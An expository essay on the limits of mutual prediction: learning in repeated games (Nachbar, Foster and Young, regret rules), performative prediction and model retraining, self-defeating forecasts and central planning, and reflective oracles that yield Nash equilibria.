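Diaconis and Freedman's example fits a two-action game badly. It depends on an unknown shape, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe, while one number describes a Moriarty who chooses between two stations with fixed probabilities. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, Bayesian estimates of fixed probabilities converge to the true values, provided that the prior doesn't exclude a region around them. Convergence could fail if Moriarty's choices depend on an unlimited amount of past play,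 because his strategy then also takes infinitely many numbers to describe. But the example isn't about such strategies, and learning fails in the chase for a more direct reason, which is that Moriarty won't keep $q$ fixed if he is learning too.

### Nachbar's conflict between prediction and optimisation

Suppose each man thinks that the other chooses between the stations with a fixed probability, and estimates that probability from the other's past choices. His estimate will almost never make the two stations equally good for him, so he always goes to the better one, and switches when his estimate crosses the point where they are equal. Neither man therefore uses a fixed probability, though each is sure that the other does. We could widen their beliefs to include more complicated strategies, but their best responses would then become more complicated too.

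In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996; final version 1997) asks whether beliefs could ever be wide enough. They can't cover every strategy. For any rule, Bayesian or not, that forecasts Moriarty's next station from the record, there is a strategy that goes to Dover whenever the rule gives Dover a probability of one half or less, and to Canterbury otherwise. Against this strategy, the forecast is wrong by at least one half every day.

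Holmes must therefore concentrate on some limited set of strategies, which Nachbar calls conventional. The set might contain all strategies that depend only on the last ten days, or all that a program can carry out. Nachbar wants the set to be neutral, so that choosing it doesn't amount to assuming an equilibrium. Among other things, it must treat the two players alike, and if it contains a strategy, it must also contain the same strategy with the actions swapped. Nachbar also requires that each man be able to learn to predict any conventional strategy of the other, whichever conventional strategy he uses himself, and that each have a conventional strategy that is a best response to his beliefs.

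In the capture-or-escape chase these demands conflict:

1. Let $s$ be a conventional strategy that is a best response to Holmes's beliefs, and suppose first that it involves no chance.
2. By neutrality, $s$ is also conventional for Moriarty. Both men see the same history, so a Moriarty who follows $s$ goes wherever Holmes goes and catches him every day.
3. Holmes can learn to predict this Moriarty. He would then expect to lose a point a day by continuing with $s$.
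4. He could average 0 by tossing a fair coin, so $s$ is not a best response after all.

If $s$ involves chance, every definite strategy it could turn into is also a best response. Neutrality requires at least one of these to be conventional, and the argument applies to that one.

Nachbar proves this for discounted games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, one that is never worse than any other, as long as the players are impatient enough. In Matching Pennies, Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Battle of the Sexes, it holds however patient they are. In a Nash equilibrium, players predict each other and optimise, but Nachbar argues that caution alone can't bring them to that state, because their beliefs must already fit together to a large extent before play begins. He doesn't claim that real players must fail to predict each other, or even that they are likely to.

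Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty each give positive probability to every total program. Such priors exist because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and they let each man learn to predict any computable opponent. By Nachbar's theorem, however, the two can't both have computable best responses to their beliefs. If both best respond, at least one must play a strategy outside the class that their priors cover, and the grain of truth is lost. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a related problem for agents who extrapolate sequences of zeros and ones. Some learning methods that always work when we ignore limits on computation become severely restrictive when we account for those limits. A later section describes classes of strategies, built with reflective oracles, that do contain their own best responses.

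### Rational players who never learn to predict

Under Nachbar's theorem, players might still learn to predict each other if their beliefs happen to be well chosen. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, rule this out for certain games in which the players are unsure of each other's payoffs.

In their example, A and B play Matching Pennies once a day for small prizes. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes the prizes. We assume for now that both players think only about the next day.

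Suppose A predicts tails and therefore shows tails. If B is a good predictor, she foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is randomising, and a rational player randomises only if both sides of the penny are exactly equally good for her. Suppose that B, after ten days of play, thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127. To randomise, she needs

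$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake}),$$

where $u$ is her own payoff. If her tastes could take any value in some range, the chance that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. At any point in play only finitely many histories are possible, so she can hold only finitely many different forecasts, and the chance that any of them makes her exactly indifferent is also zero. Every day, then, at least one of the two predicts badly. James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future.

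Foster and Young extend it to players with any discount factor below 1. They take a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses every action, and add to each payoff a small random amount between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$. Chance fixes these amounts once, before play begins. Each player knows his own payoffs and the distribution from which the other's come, and learns only from observed actions. A player learns to predict if

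$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - q_t\rVert^2 = 0,$$

where $p_t$ is his forecast for day $t$ and $q_t$ gives the probabilities the opponent actually uses that day. This allows occasional bad forecasts. The theorem says that if $\lambda$ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, it is certain that somebody never learns to predict and that play doesn't come close to Nash equilibrium. No prior beliefs or learning rules can prevent this as long as the players optimise exactly.

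The proof is longer for patient players, because they might follow predictable patterns without randomising. Foster and Young first show that if both players predict well for long enough, neither can expect to gain much, since the game is nearly zero-sum and either could toss a fair coin. If one player then became almost sure to take a particular action, the other would foresee it and win a large amount that day. So both must keep randomising for as many days in a row as we like. A player who does that must be indifferent between sticking to one action for the whole stretch and sticking to the other. Raising both of his payoffs from one action by the same amount makes sticking to that action steadily more attractive, so at most one size of increase makes him indifferent. The chance of having exactly those payoffs is again zero.

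The result is consistent with Harsanyi's purification, which requires players to have correct beliefs only about the population of possible opponents. Holmes's private whims lead Moriarty to expect him at Dover with a probability of about 40 per cent, and this forecast is right on average over all the tastes Holmes might have. Foster and Young require correct beliefs about the particular Holmes whom Moriarty meets every day, who has fixed tastes and goes to one station for certain.

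The abstract of an early manuscript of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* says that somebody predicts badly in almost every period. The published abstract says only that predictions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. The published wording fits the theorem better, because average errors could fail to shrink to zero even with long stretches of good forecasts.

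### Learning rules that give up prediction or exact optimisation

Players can produce regular behaviour without randomising or predicting each other well. In fictitious play, each player forecasts the other's next move from the frequencies of his past moves and plays a best response. If Moriarty has gone to Dover on 51 of the first 100 days, Holmes gives Dover a probability of 0.51 and gets out at Canterbury. Moriarty may also put the probability that Holmes gets out at Canterbury near one half, when it is actually 1. Yet as Foster and Young point out, the long-run frequencies in games like Matching Pennies converge to the mixed equilibrium.

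Regret-based rules do not use forecasts. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published the best-known one in 2000. Suppose that over 100 days Holmes has gone to Dover 60 times, and Moriarty has caught him on 40 of them. Holmes scored −20 points on those 60 days and would have scored 20 by choosing Canterbury instead. His regret about Dover is therefore 40 points, or an average of 0.4 per day over the 100 days. If he went to Dover yesterday, he switches to Canterbury today with a probability proportional to that regret. If he has no regret, he goes to Dover again. To apply the rule, he needs to know only both men's past choices and his own payoffs.

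Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all players follow this rule, the long-run frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, an outsider could draw a pair of choices at random and tell each player only his own part, and neither would gain by disobeying if the other obeyed. In the capture-or-escape chase, let $x_{CD}$ be the probability that Holmes is told Canterbury and Moriarty Dover, and so on for the other pairs. The conditions for obedience are

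$$x_{CD} \ge x_{CC} \ge x_{DC} \ge x_{DD} \ge x_{CD}.$$

These are the four steps of the original chase, one for each man at each station, and they form the same circle. Here, though, the circle forces all four probabilities to equal one quarter, so two men who consider only their past regrets end up with the frequencies of von Neumann's solution. In other games, the rule may lead to correlated equilibria that aren't Nash equilibria. The theorem also concerns averages over many days, so Holmes may still be quite predictable on any given day.

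Foster and Young returned to the problem in 2003 with players who predict but optimise only approximately. Each player holds a hypothesis about the other's strategy and chooses an almost-best response to it. From time to time he tests the hypothesis against the other's recent actions, and if it fails, he picks a new one at random. With suitable tests, the players' strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game most of the time, even though neither player starts out knowing the other's payoffs or strategy. The random search may take a very long time, and the players never settle permanently, because a correct hypothesis will occasionally fail a test by chance.

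The 2001 theorem does not apply to these players because an almost-best response can mix two actions that are not quite equally good. Suppose Holmes believes that Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.501. To optimise exactly, Holmes must get out at Canterbury every time, which Moriarty would exploit if he foresaw it. If Holmes tosses a coin instead, he expects to score 0.002 points a day less, and Moriarty can learn the probability of each choice.

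## Forecasters and planners inside the system they predict

Players in a game each try to predict someone who is trying to predict them. A pollster who publishes a forecast has a simpler problem, because voters can react to the forecast without predicting him. But their reaction may make the forecast wrong, so he has to find one that will be right after voters have read it. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts defeat themselves. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, replied that a public forecast can come true under fairly mild conditions.

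### Forecasts that come true after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private forecasts, which influence nobody, from public ones, and showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain this result with a response function $R$, where $R(f)$ is the outcome if someone publishes the forecast $f$. The forecast comes true if $R(f) = f$. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and small changes in the forecast make only small changes in the outcome. Then $R(f) - f$ can't be negative at $f = 0$ or positive at $f = 1$, and since it changes continuously, it must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, which Nash used to prove that equilibria exist.

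For example, suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to help the underdog, so each point by which a forecast exceeds 50 per cent costs her half a point:

$$R(f) = 0.6 - 0.5\,(f - 0.5) = 0.85 - 0.5f.$$

In a simple example, a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if no forecast were published, but each point above 50 in a published forecast loses her half a point. If the pollster publishes 60 per cent, she gets 55. Solving $f = 0.85 - 0.5f$ gives the forecast that is correct when published, about 56.7 per cent, though it would have been wrong if he had kept it private. If voters prefer to join the winning side instead, so that each point above 50 gains her half a point, the correct public forecast is 70 per cent.

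The proof doesn't give the pollster the response function. Suppose he can run many similar polls and always publishes the last result as his next forecast. With the underdog effect above, he publishes 60, 55, 57.5 and 56.25, halving his distance from the correct forecast each time. But if each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's result by 1.2 points, then $R(f) = 1.2 - 1.2f$ for forecasts near the middle, and he publishes 60, 48, 62.4 and 45.1, swinging ever more widely around the correct forecast of 54.5. He would do better to notice that 60 was too high and 48 too low, and try 54 next. Because he has only one number to find, he can keep halving the interval as long as the voters' reactions stay the same.

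A forecast can also come true when the response to it isn't continuous. Suppose all of a bank's depositors withdraw their money if the published forecast is that more than half of them will, and otherwise none do. Then "everyone" and "no one" are both correct forecasts, and the forecaster decides whether the bank survives by choosing which to publish.

In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg still maintained that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where public forecasts of social events tend to defeat themselves. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) had shown that in a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. The usual assumptions about an economy therefore don't guarantee the conditions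 that the 1954 proof needs.

### Reactions that jump

Suppose a town will flood unless it builds a barrier, and that it builds one only if the published probability of a flood is above one half. Then

$$R(f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f \le \tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } f > \tfrac12,\end{cases}$$

and no forecast comes true. A forecast of 50 per cent brings the flood, and one of 51 per cent prevents it. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss this response function and point out that a forecaster who always publishes the last outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

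Such jumps occur wherever people act on a cut-off value. Doctors may treat patients whose predicted risk is above a set level, and schools may help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off. Vote shares also jump, because votes come in whole numbers, but in an electorate of a million, one voter changes the share by only a millionth. Some forecast will therefore be almost exactly right unless many voters react at the same forecast value.

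Randomising helps the flood forecaster, though less than it helps Holmes. If he tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 50 or 50.1 per cent, the town floods half the time, which nearly matches his average forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can efficiently find randomised forecasts of this kind for any response, including one that jumps, as long as the forecasts influence only the outcomes and not the data they are based on. The forecasts are calibrated, meaning they match the outcomes on average, both overall and in any of a chosen set of tests. After $n$ observations, the remaining error is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

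Perdomo offers this as an answer to the question that Morgenstern and Simon raised, but how good an answer it is depends on the tests. Checking the two flood forecasts separately shows that a flood follows every 50 and never follows a 50.1. Perdomo's guarantee for a finite set of tests doesn't cover this check, because it assumes that each test changes continuously with the forecast and so can't treat 50 and 50.1 very differently. Holmes's coin hides his station until Moriarty has chosen, but the town reads the forecast after the toss and can respond to the result.

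Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. Suppose a bank fails with exactly the probability that the newspapers publish. If they publish one half, it fails half the time, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated but as uninformative as possible. If they publish 0, the bank never fails, and the forecast is both calibrated and exact. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass every calibration test and still have a larger average error than every forecaster he is compared with, when each is judged on the outcomes that their own forecasts would have produced.

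### When retraining settles

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. Their forecaster uses a model that makes a separate prediction for each person, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. He sets the model's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, to minimise a loss $\ell$, which measures the model's errors on past data. But people react to the model, so using $\theta$ produces new data with a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The forecaster then retrains the model on the latest data. After using $\theta_t$, he chooses the $\theta_{t+1}$ that has the smallest average loss on data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$.

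A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Whether repeated retraining leads to a stable model depends on three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$ is the furthest the data can shift when the model moves by one unit.
- $\beta$ is the most the slope of the loss can change when the data shift by one unit.
- $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards.

If the model moves by one unit, the data shift by at most $\varepsilon$. This changes the slope of the average loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$, which moves the best-fitting model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, and each round of retraining brings the forecaster closer to it. After $k$ rounds, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show,

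$$\lVert \theta_k - \theta_{PS} \rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k} \lVert \theta_0 - \theta_{PS} \rVert .$$

If the pollster's loss is the squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the ratio equals $\varepsilon$, the strength of the voters' reaction. At 0.5 his forecasts settle, and at 1.2 they swing ever more widely. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition for cases where a share $\alpha$ of the data doesn't react to the model. The ratio is then $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so if half the voters never read polls, a reaction of 1.2 among the others gives a ratio of 0.6, and retraining settles. But if the data that doesn't react to the model changes for other reasons, the stable model keeps moving.

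When the ratio is above 1, the pollster could find his number by repeatedly halving an interval, but a model may have thousands of numbers to adjust. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once the ratio is slightly above 1. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no one knows an efficient method. This holds even if the loss is a squared error and the data shift linearly, as in the election example. They also prove that any method that learns about the response only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

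Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. However the system responds to the forecasts, the forecaster can find a stable mixture by using a no-regret method, which updates a model so that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The forecaster then chooses with equal probability among the models the method has used so far.

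In the flood example, he can forecast the average of all past outcomes instead of the last one. Starting from 0, his forecasts are

$$0,\; 1,\; \tfrac12,\; \tfrac23,\; \tfrac12,\; \tfrac35,\; \tfrac12,\; \tfrac47,\;\dots$$

The forecasts approach one half, and the town floods every other time. A mixture of the later forecasts is almost stable, because always forecasting one half would have done hardly any better on the same floods. But each forecast is still wrong by about one half. Similarly, players in fictitious play can reach the equilibrium frequencies while predicting badly every day.

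Trying out a new model may take months, so Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, ask how many a forecaster has to try. For a model with $d$ adjustable numbers and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, their method needs about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ models, up to smaller factors, while the number for the earlier method grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. They also prove that no method can do much better when the allowed error is small. If the ratio in the 2020 condition is at most 1, the forecaster can then replace the mixture with its average and get a single stable model. For example, if each point in the poll lowers the candidate's vote by exactly one point, the pollster who starts at 60 alternates between 60 and 50, but a forecast of 55, their average, comes true.

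### An agent who does the opposite

The town in the flood example makes every forecast false without meaning to. A contrary agent does so on purpose, taking the right door when someone tells him he will take the left. This requires no intelligence or free will. A lamp can do it if it is wired to light up only when a sensor reads the word "off".

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that such an agent can be unpredictable even if he isn't told the forecast. Suppose the predictor knows everything relevant about the agent, including the laws that govern him, and has enough time to calculate what he will do. If the agent has the same information and enough time, he can repeat the calculation, find out the forecast, and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if laws of nature determine them.

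David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the predictor and the agent can't both have enough time. If the predictor needs three hours, the agent needs more than three hours to repeat the calculation and act on it. But what the agent does depends on his own calculation, so the predictor has to allow for that too. For any agent there may be a predictor with enough time to finish, and for any predictor an agent with enough time to outguess him, but Scriven's argument needs a single pair in which both finish. His description doesn't show that such a pair is possible.

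The two programs in the chase that simulate each other run into the same problem. In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2021), the philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces Scriven's paradox to Turing's halting problem. The paradox assumes that whatever the laws of nature determine is also predictable in principle. This is false, because a computer running a fixed program is completely determined by its starting state, yet no general method can always predict whether it will ever stop. The assumption can also fail for a contrary agent who runs through a calculation before acting.

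But Turing's theorem is about programs that may run forever, and a person choosing a door has to choose before it closes. If we know he will act within an hour, we can always find out what he does by waiting an hour, so the question for agents with deadlines is whether anyone can know sooner.

### Predicting a computer as fast as your own

David Wolpert, a computer scientist trained in physics, approached this question without assuming anything about the laws of nature or the power of the computer. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* describes his "inference devices", which include anything we can set up, ask a question and get an answer from, such as a set of scales, a computer or a person. Wolpert proves that no such device can correctly answer every question about the universe it is in. Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined a demon that knows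 the position and velocity of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. If the demon is part of the universe, we can ask it whether its answer to this very question will be "no", and it will be wrong whether it answers "yes" or "no".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Scientific American that this limit had always seemed pretty obvious to him and that he doubted Laplace would have disagreed, though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions. A question about the demon's own answer is indeed a rather artificial test. The argument becomes more relevant to economics with two devices. Suppose an economy contains two computers, and each can always predict the other's output before it appears. We set the first to print its prediction of the second's output, and the second to print the opposite of its prediction of the first's output. If both predictions were right,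 the outputs would have to be both the same and different. So at least one computer must fail, for the same reason that Holmes and Moriarty can't both foresee each other's stations.

Koppl and Rosser's third argument applies Wolpert's result to economic forecasting. An economy contains many computers and people who calculate. A forecaster within it cannot always predict the whole economy if another person or computer there can calculate as well as he can, even if the past completely determines the future.

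Suppose a forecasting program could take any program that finishes within an hour and always predict correctly, within 50 minutes on the same kind of machine, whether it will print 0 or 1. We could then write a rival program that runs the forecasting program on the rival's own text and prints the other number. The rival would finish within the hour and the forecast would be wrong, so no such forecasting program can exist. This limit differs from the one in the earlier proof that no program can best respond to every program, because here anyone can compute the rival's output by running it for an hour.

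A machine ten times as fast could forecast all these one-hour programs in time, so the limit depends on who has the faster machine. In the earlier proof, Holmes has to be right about every program Moriarty could use, however long it runs, and no increase in speed makes that possible. Wolpert's result holds even for infinitely fast computers, but only because a rival inside the same universe could be just as fast.

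### What follows for a central planner

Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether a central planner could replace the market. Early critics often pointed to the amount of arithmetic. Before the First World War, Vilfredo Pareto had counted 70,699 equations for an economy with 100 people and 700 goods. Better computers and methods have weakened that objection, and some socialists now believe it no longer applies. Nguyen (2024), in *The Incompleteness of Central Planning*, argues that planning would remain impossible even with all the relevant data and as much computing power as the planner wanted.

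Self-reference leads to contradiction only when something in the system reacts so as to make every possible answer wrong. Kleene proved that a program can use its own text, and a pollster can publish a prediction that correctly accounts for its own effects. Nguyen, drawing on Koppl and Rosser, Wolpert and Gödel, therefore overstates the case in saying that self-reference always leads to contradiction.

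Allin Cottrell, Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson, who defend planning, argue that any limit on computation applies to markets too. If a problem has no computable solution, traders with computers can't solve it either. Nguyen replies that human minds can grasp truths that no machine can, a view associated with the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. But Gödel, whom Nguyen quotes, said only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are questions about numbers that the mind can't decide. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, it is unclear why the ability to grasp mathematical truths would help anyone set the price of steel, or why planners would lack it.

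Nguyen also quotes a better reply by Koppl, that markets "do not have to know what they are doing". Prices can move towards an equilibrium that nobody has calculated, so a market can work without a forecast of its own behaviour. A planner who wants to specify next year's output, however, has to predict how people will react. This difference counts only against planners who fix output in advance, and some of the proposals that Nguyen criticises would instead adjust output as consumers reveal what they want.

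Devereaux (2019), in *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability*, extends Koppl's argument to government by algorithm. She adopts Wolpert's practical sense of "computable", in which a process is computable only if a computer can reproduce it faster than it unfolds. She argues that government experts can't do this for a whole society because people keep creating new opportunities and institutions. She therefore expects many public and private providers of algorithmic governance to use growing computing power better than the state alone would. The limit on prediction doesn't establish this by itself, because a private firm is also inside the economy and can't predict it any better than a ministry can. Her case also depends on the claim that many separate providers adapt faster than a single one.

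A planner can also avoid the problem if he needs only good approximations. Wolpert's theorem implies that a forecaster must sometimes be wrong, but it doesn't determine how often or by how much. Suppose one of a thousand equal firms reads the planner's forecast and either shuts down or doubles its output to spite him. Total output changes by only 0.1 per cent, and the plan still works. The plan is at greater risk if one contrary firm produces half the steel, or if thousands of traders all react to the same forecast.

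Keeping the forecast private is less reliable. People can't react to a forecast they don't know, so secrecy works if nobody outside the ministry can reconstruct the forecast. But the planner will presumably act on it, and others may infer it from his orders for coal and railway wagons. A rival with the same data and a faster computer could also work out the forecast and then act against it, as Scriven's agent does.

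The planner can also commit to a decision and let others respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In the earlier market with two sellers and a price of $12 - a - b$, each earns 16 if both bring 4. If the first seller publicly commits to 6, the second does best to bring 3, and the first earns 18. The first seller still needs to know how his rival responds to a quantity, but the rival doesn't have to predict what he will bring. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the same terms to describe a forecaster who minimises his loss after people have reacted to his forecast, and they call his influence on the data "steering". A large digital platform can reduce its errors by changing what people do as well as by learning what they want.

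Commitment has drawbacks. If Holmes commits to Dover, Moriarty catches him, so a planner facing an opponent with opposing interests must commit to a lottery over the options. Finding the best commitment can also be NP-hard, which means that no one knows an efficient method that works in every case. Anagnostides and colleagues note that this happens when people adjust their data to get a better result from a classifier. The planner still has to know how people will respond.

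Hayek's best-known argument against planning, from 1945, is that the relevant knowledge is dispersed among millions of people. A foreman knows which machine is about to fail, and a shopkeeper knows what her customers will accept instead of butter. Much of this never reaches a planner. The argument doesn't depend on self-reference, and Hayek accepted that a planner who had all this knowledge could solve the problem in principle. Koppl and Rosser's limit would still apply to that planner. Morgenstern's silent observer outside the economy escapes their limit, but he would still need a way to collect what the foreman and the shopkeeper know.

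The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has applied Hayek's argument to artificial intelligence. His main example is a challenge in which 160 teams used machine learning and years of detailed data to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents. Their models did only slightly better than chance. Sunstein blames missing data, and concedes that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events. Wolpert's theorem rules this out for an AI inside the world it predicts. But the theorem has little bearing on this challenge, because the families weren't trying to prove the forecasts wrong and probably never saw them.

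## Constructions in which programs predict each other consistently

When Holmes's and Moriarty's programs try to predict each other by simulation, each simulation starts another and neither program reaches a decision. Theorists have avoided this regress in two ways. The programs can consult an idealised device that gives consistent answers about the programs that consult it, or they can read each other's code and follow a rule that stops the chain of simulations.

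### A device that answers questions about its own users

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can settle. An oracle for the halting problem would let Holmes predict any ordinary program. It wouldn't help him against a Moriarty who has the same oracle, because it covers only programs that don't consult it. A more powerful oracle could cover Moriarty, but predicting programs that use that oracle would take a still more powerful one. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) replaces this hierarchy with a single reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

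A query consists of a program $M$ and a fraction $p$ from 0 to 1. The program may toss coins and consult the oracle, but it must halt with probability 1 and print 0 or 1. The query asks whether $M$ prints 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle $O$ answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it has to meet two conditions:

$$P(M \text{ prints } 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1 \text{ for certain},$$
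$$P(M \text{ prints } 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0 \text{ for certain}.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any odds. Each call is a separate draw, even if a program repeats the same query.

Now let $M$ query the oracle about itself with $p = \tfrac12$ and print the opposite of the answer. Kleene's recursion theorem allows $M$ to use its own text in this way. If $x$ is the probability that the oracle answers 1, then $M$ prints 1 with probability $1 - x$. There are three cases:

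- If $x$ is below one half, $M$ prints 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then answer 1 for certain, so $x$ would have to be 1.
- If $x$ is above one half, $M$ prints 1 less than half the time, so $x$ would have to be 0.
- If $x$ is one half, $M$ prints 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin. If $M$ uses $p = 0.6$ instead, the oracle has to answer 1 with probability 0.4, and $M$ then prints 1 with probability 0.6. In both examples $M$ prints the opposite of every answer it gets, but no answer is wrong, because the query is about the probability that $M$ prints 1, not what it prints on a particular run.

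### Why a reflective oracle exists

To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano start with two infinite lists. One gives, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The other gives, for every program, the probability that it prints 1. The lists need not agree with each other at first. An operation then turns them into new lists:

1. For each query $(M, p)$, it compares $p$ with the old entry for $M$. The new probability of answering 1 is 1 if that entry is above $p$, 0 if it is below, and any value at all if the two are equal.
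2. For each program, it looks one step ahead. If the program halts at once, its new entry is 1 or 0, depending on what it prints. After an ordinary step, the new entry is the old entry for the rest of the program. If the step is a coin toss or an oracle call, the new entry is the average of the old entries for the two possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities.

If the operation can return the lists unchanged, they describe a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some pair of lists has this property. The oracle's answer jumps from 0 to 1 as a program's probability passes $p$, much as best responses jump in Nash's 1950 proof. At $p$ itself, the oracle may randomise, answering 1 with any probability from 0 to 1.

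In the second step, the entry for a program that loops forever only has to equal itself, so any number satisfies the condition. The proof therefore also covers programs that may not halt, but the oracle can treat the missing probability as if the program had printed 0, 1 or a random mixture of the two. This freedom matters when the players have to learn.

### From consistent answers to Nash equilibrium

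Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty each have a program that makes a single query, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Holmes's program writes down another program, $E_H$, which prints 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1 + u_H(\text{Dover}) - u_H(\text{Canterbury})\big).$$

Here $u_H$ is Holmes's expected payoff from each station against Moriarty's program. $E_H$ computes it by running Moriarty's program, which is safe because it makes one query and halts. The probability is above one half exactly when Dover is the better station. Holmes's program therefore queries the oracle about $(E_H, \tfrac12)$ and sends him to Dover if the answer is 1. Moriarty's program does the same with $E_M$.

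Let $p$ and $q$ again be Holmes's and Moriarty's probabilities of going to Dover. On the 1944 payoffs, $E_H$ prints 1 with probability $1 - 5q/6$ and $E_M$ with probability $(1 + 5p)/6$. The first probability is one half when $q = 0.6$, and the second when $p = 0.4$. At any other pair $(p, q)$, the oracle's answers would make at least one man's destination certain, and the four steps of the chase would begin again. A reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 to Holmes's query with probability 0.4 and to Moriarty's with probability 0.6, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution.

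Fallenstein and colleagues prove this for games in general. When each player's program consults the oracle in this way, the players' choice probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle satisfies its two conditions on those programs' queries. The proof uses two actions per player, but a program can handle more by comparing them in pairs.

This gives a new explanation of why anyone would mix in the right proportions. Each program only uses the oracle to determine which station is better, and when the two are equally good, the oracle supplies the randomness. The programs themselves contain no coin or rule about proportions. Holmes would still lose nothing by ignoring the oracle's answer, so the oracle gives him no new reason to mix.

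Holmes's program also best responds to every Moriarty program that halts with probability 1, including those that consult the oracle about Holmes. No total program without an oracle can do this. In the earlier proof, Moriarty's program exploited the exact probability that Holmes's program printed. With the oracle, Moriarty's program can test whether that probability is above or below one half, but can't reliably detect when the probability is exactly one half.

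The oracle also determines which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose Schelling's couple are in a store with two floors, and each asks the oracle whether the second floor is better. The oracle is consistent if it answers yes to both, if it answers no to both, or if it tosses a separate fair coin for each of them, though with the coins they meet only half the time. The couple's programs are the same in all three cases. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. The players must also share one oracle. If his always answers yes and hers always answers no, the couple would never meet, even though each oracle could be consistent about its own users.

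We can find the oracle's answers to a set of $n$ queries by solving an ordinary game with $n(2B+1)$ players, provided that the programs in the queries consult the oracle only about other queries in the set, and at most $B$ times each. The chase has two queries, and each of $E_H$ and $E_M$ needs the other man's choice twice, once for each station it evaluates, so the game has ten players. Two of them represent the oracle's answers. Four copy those two to provide independent draws, and the other four play a version of Matching Pennies that forces the copies to use the right probabilities.

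### Answers that settle without announcing it

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable. A function $f$ is limit-computable if there is a total program $\phi$ such that

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\phi(x,k) = f(x).$$

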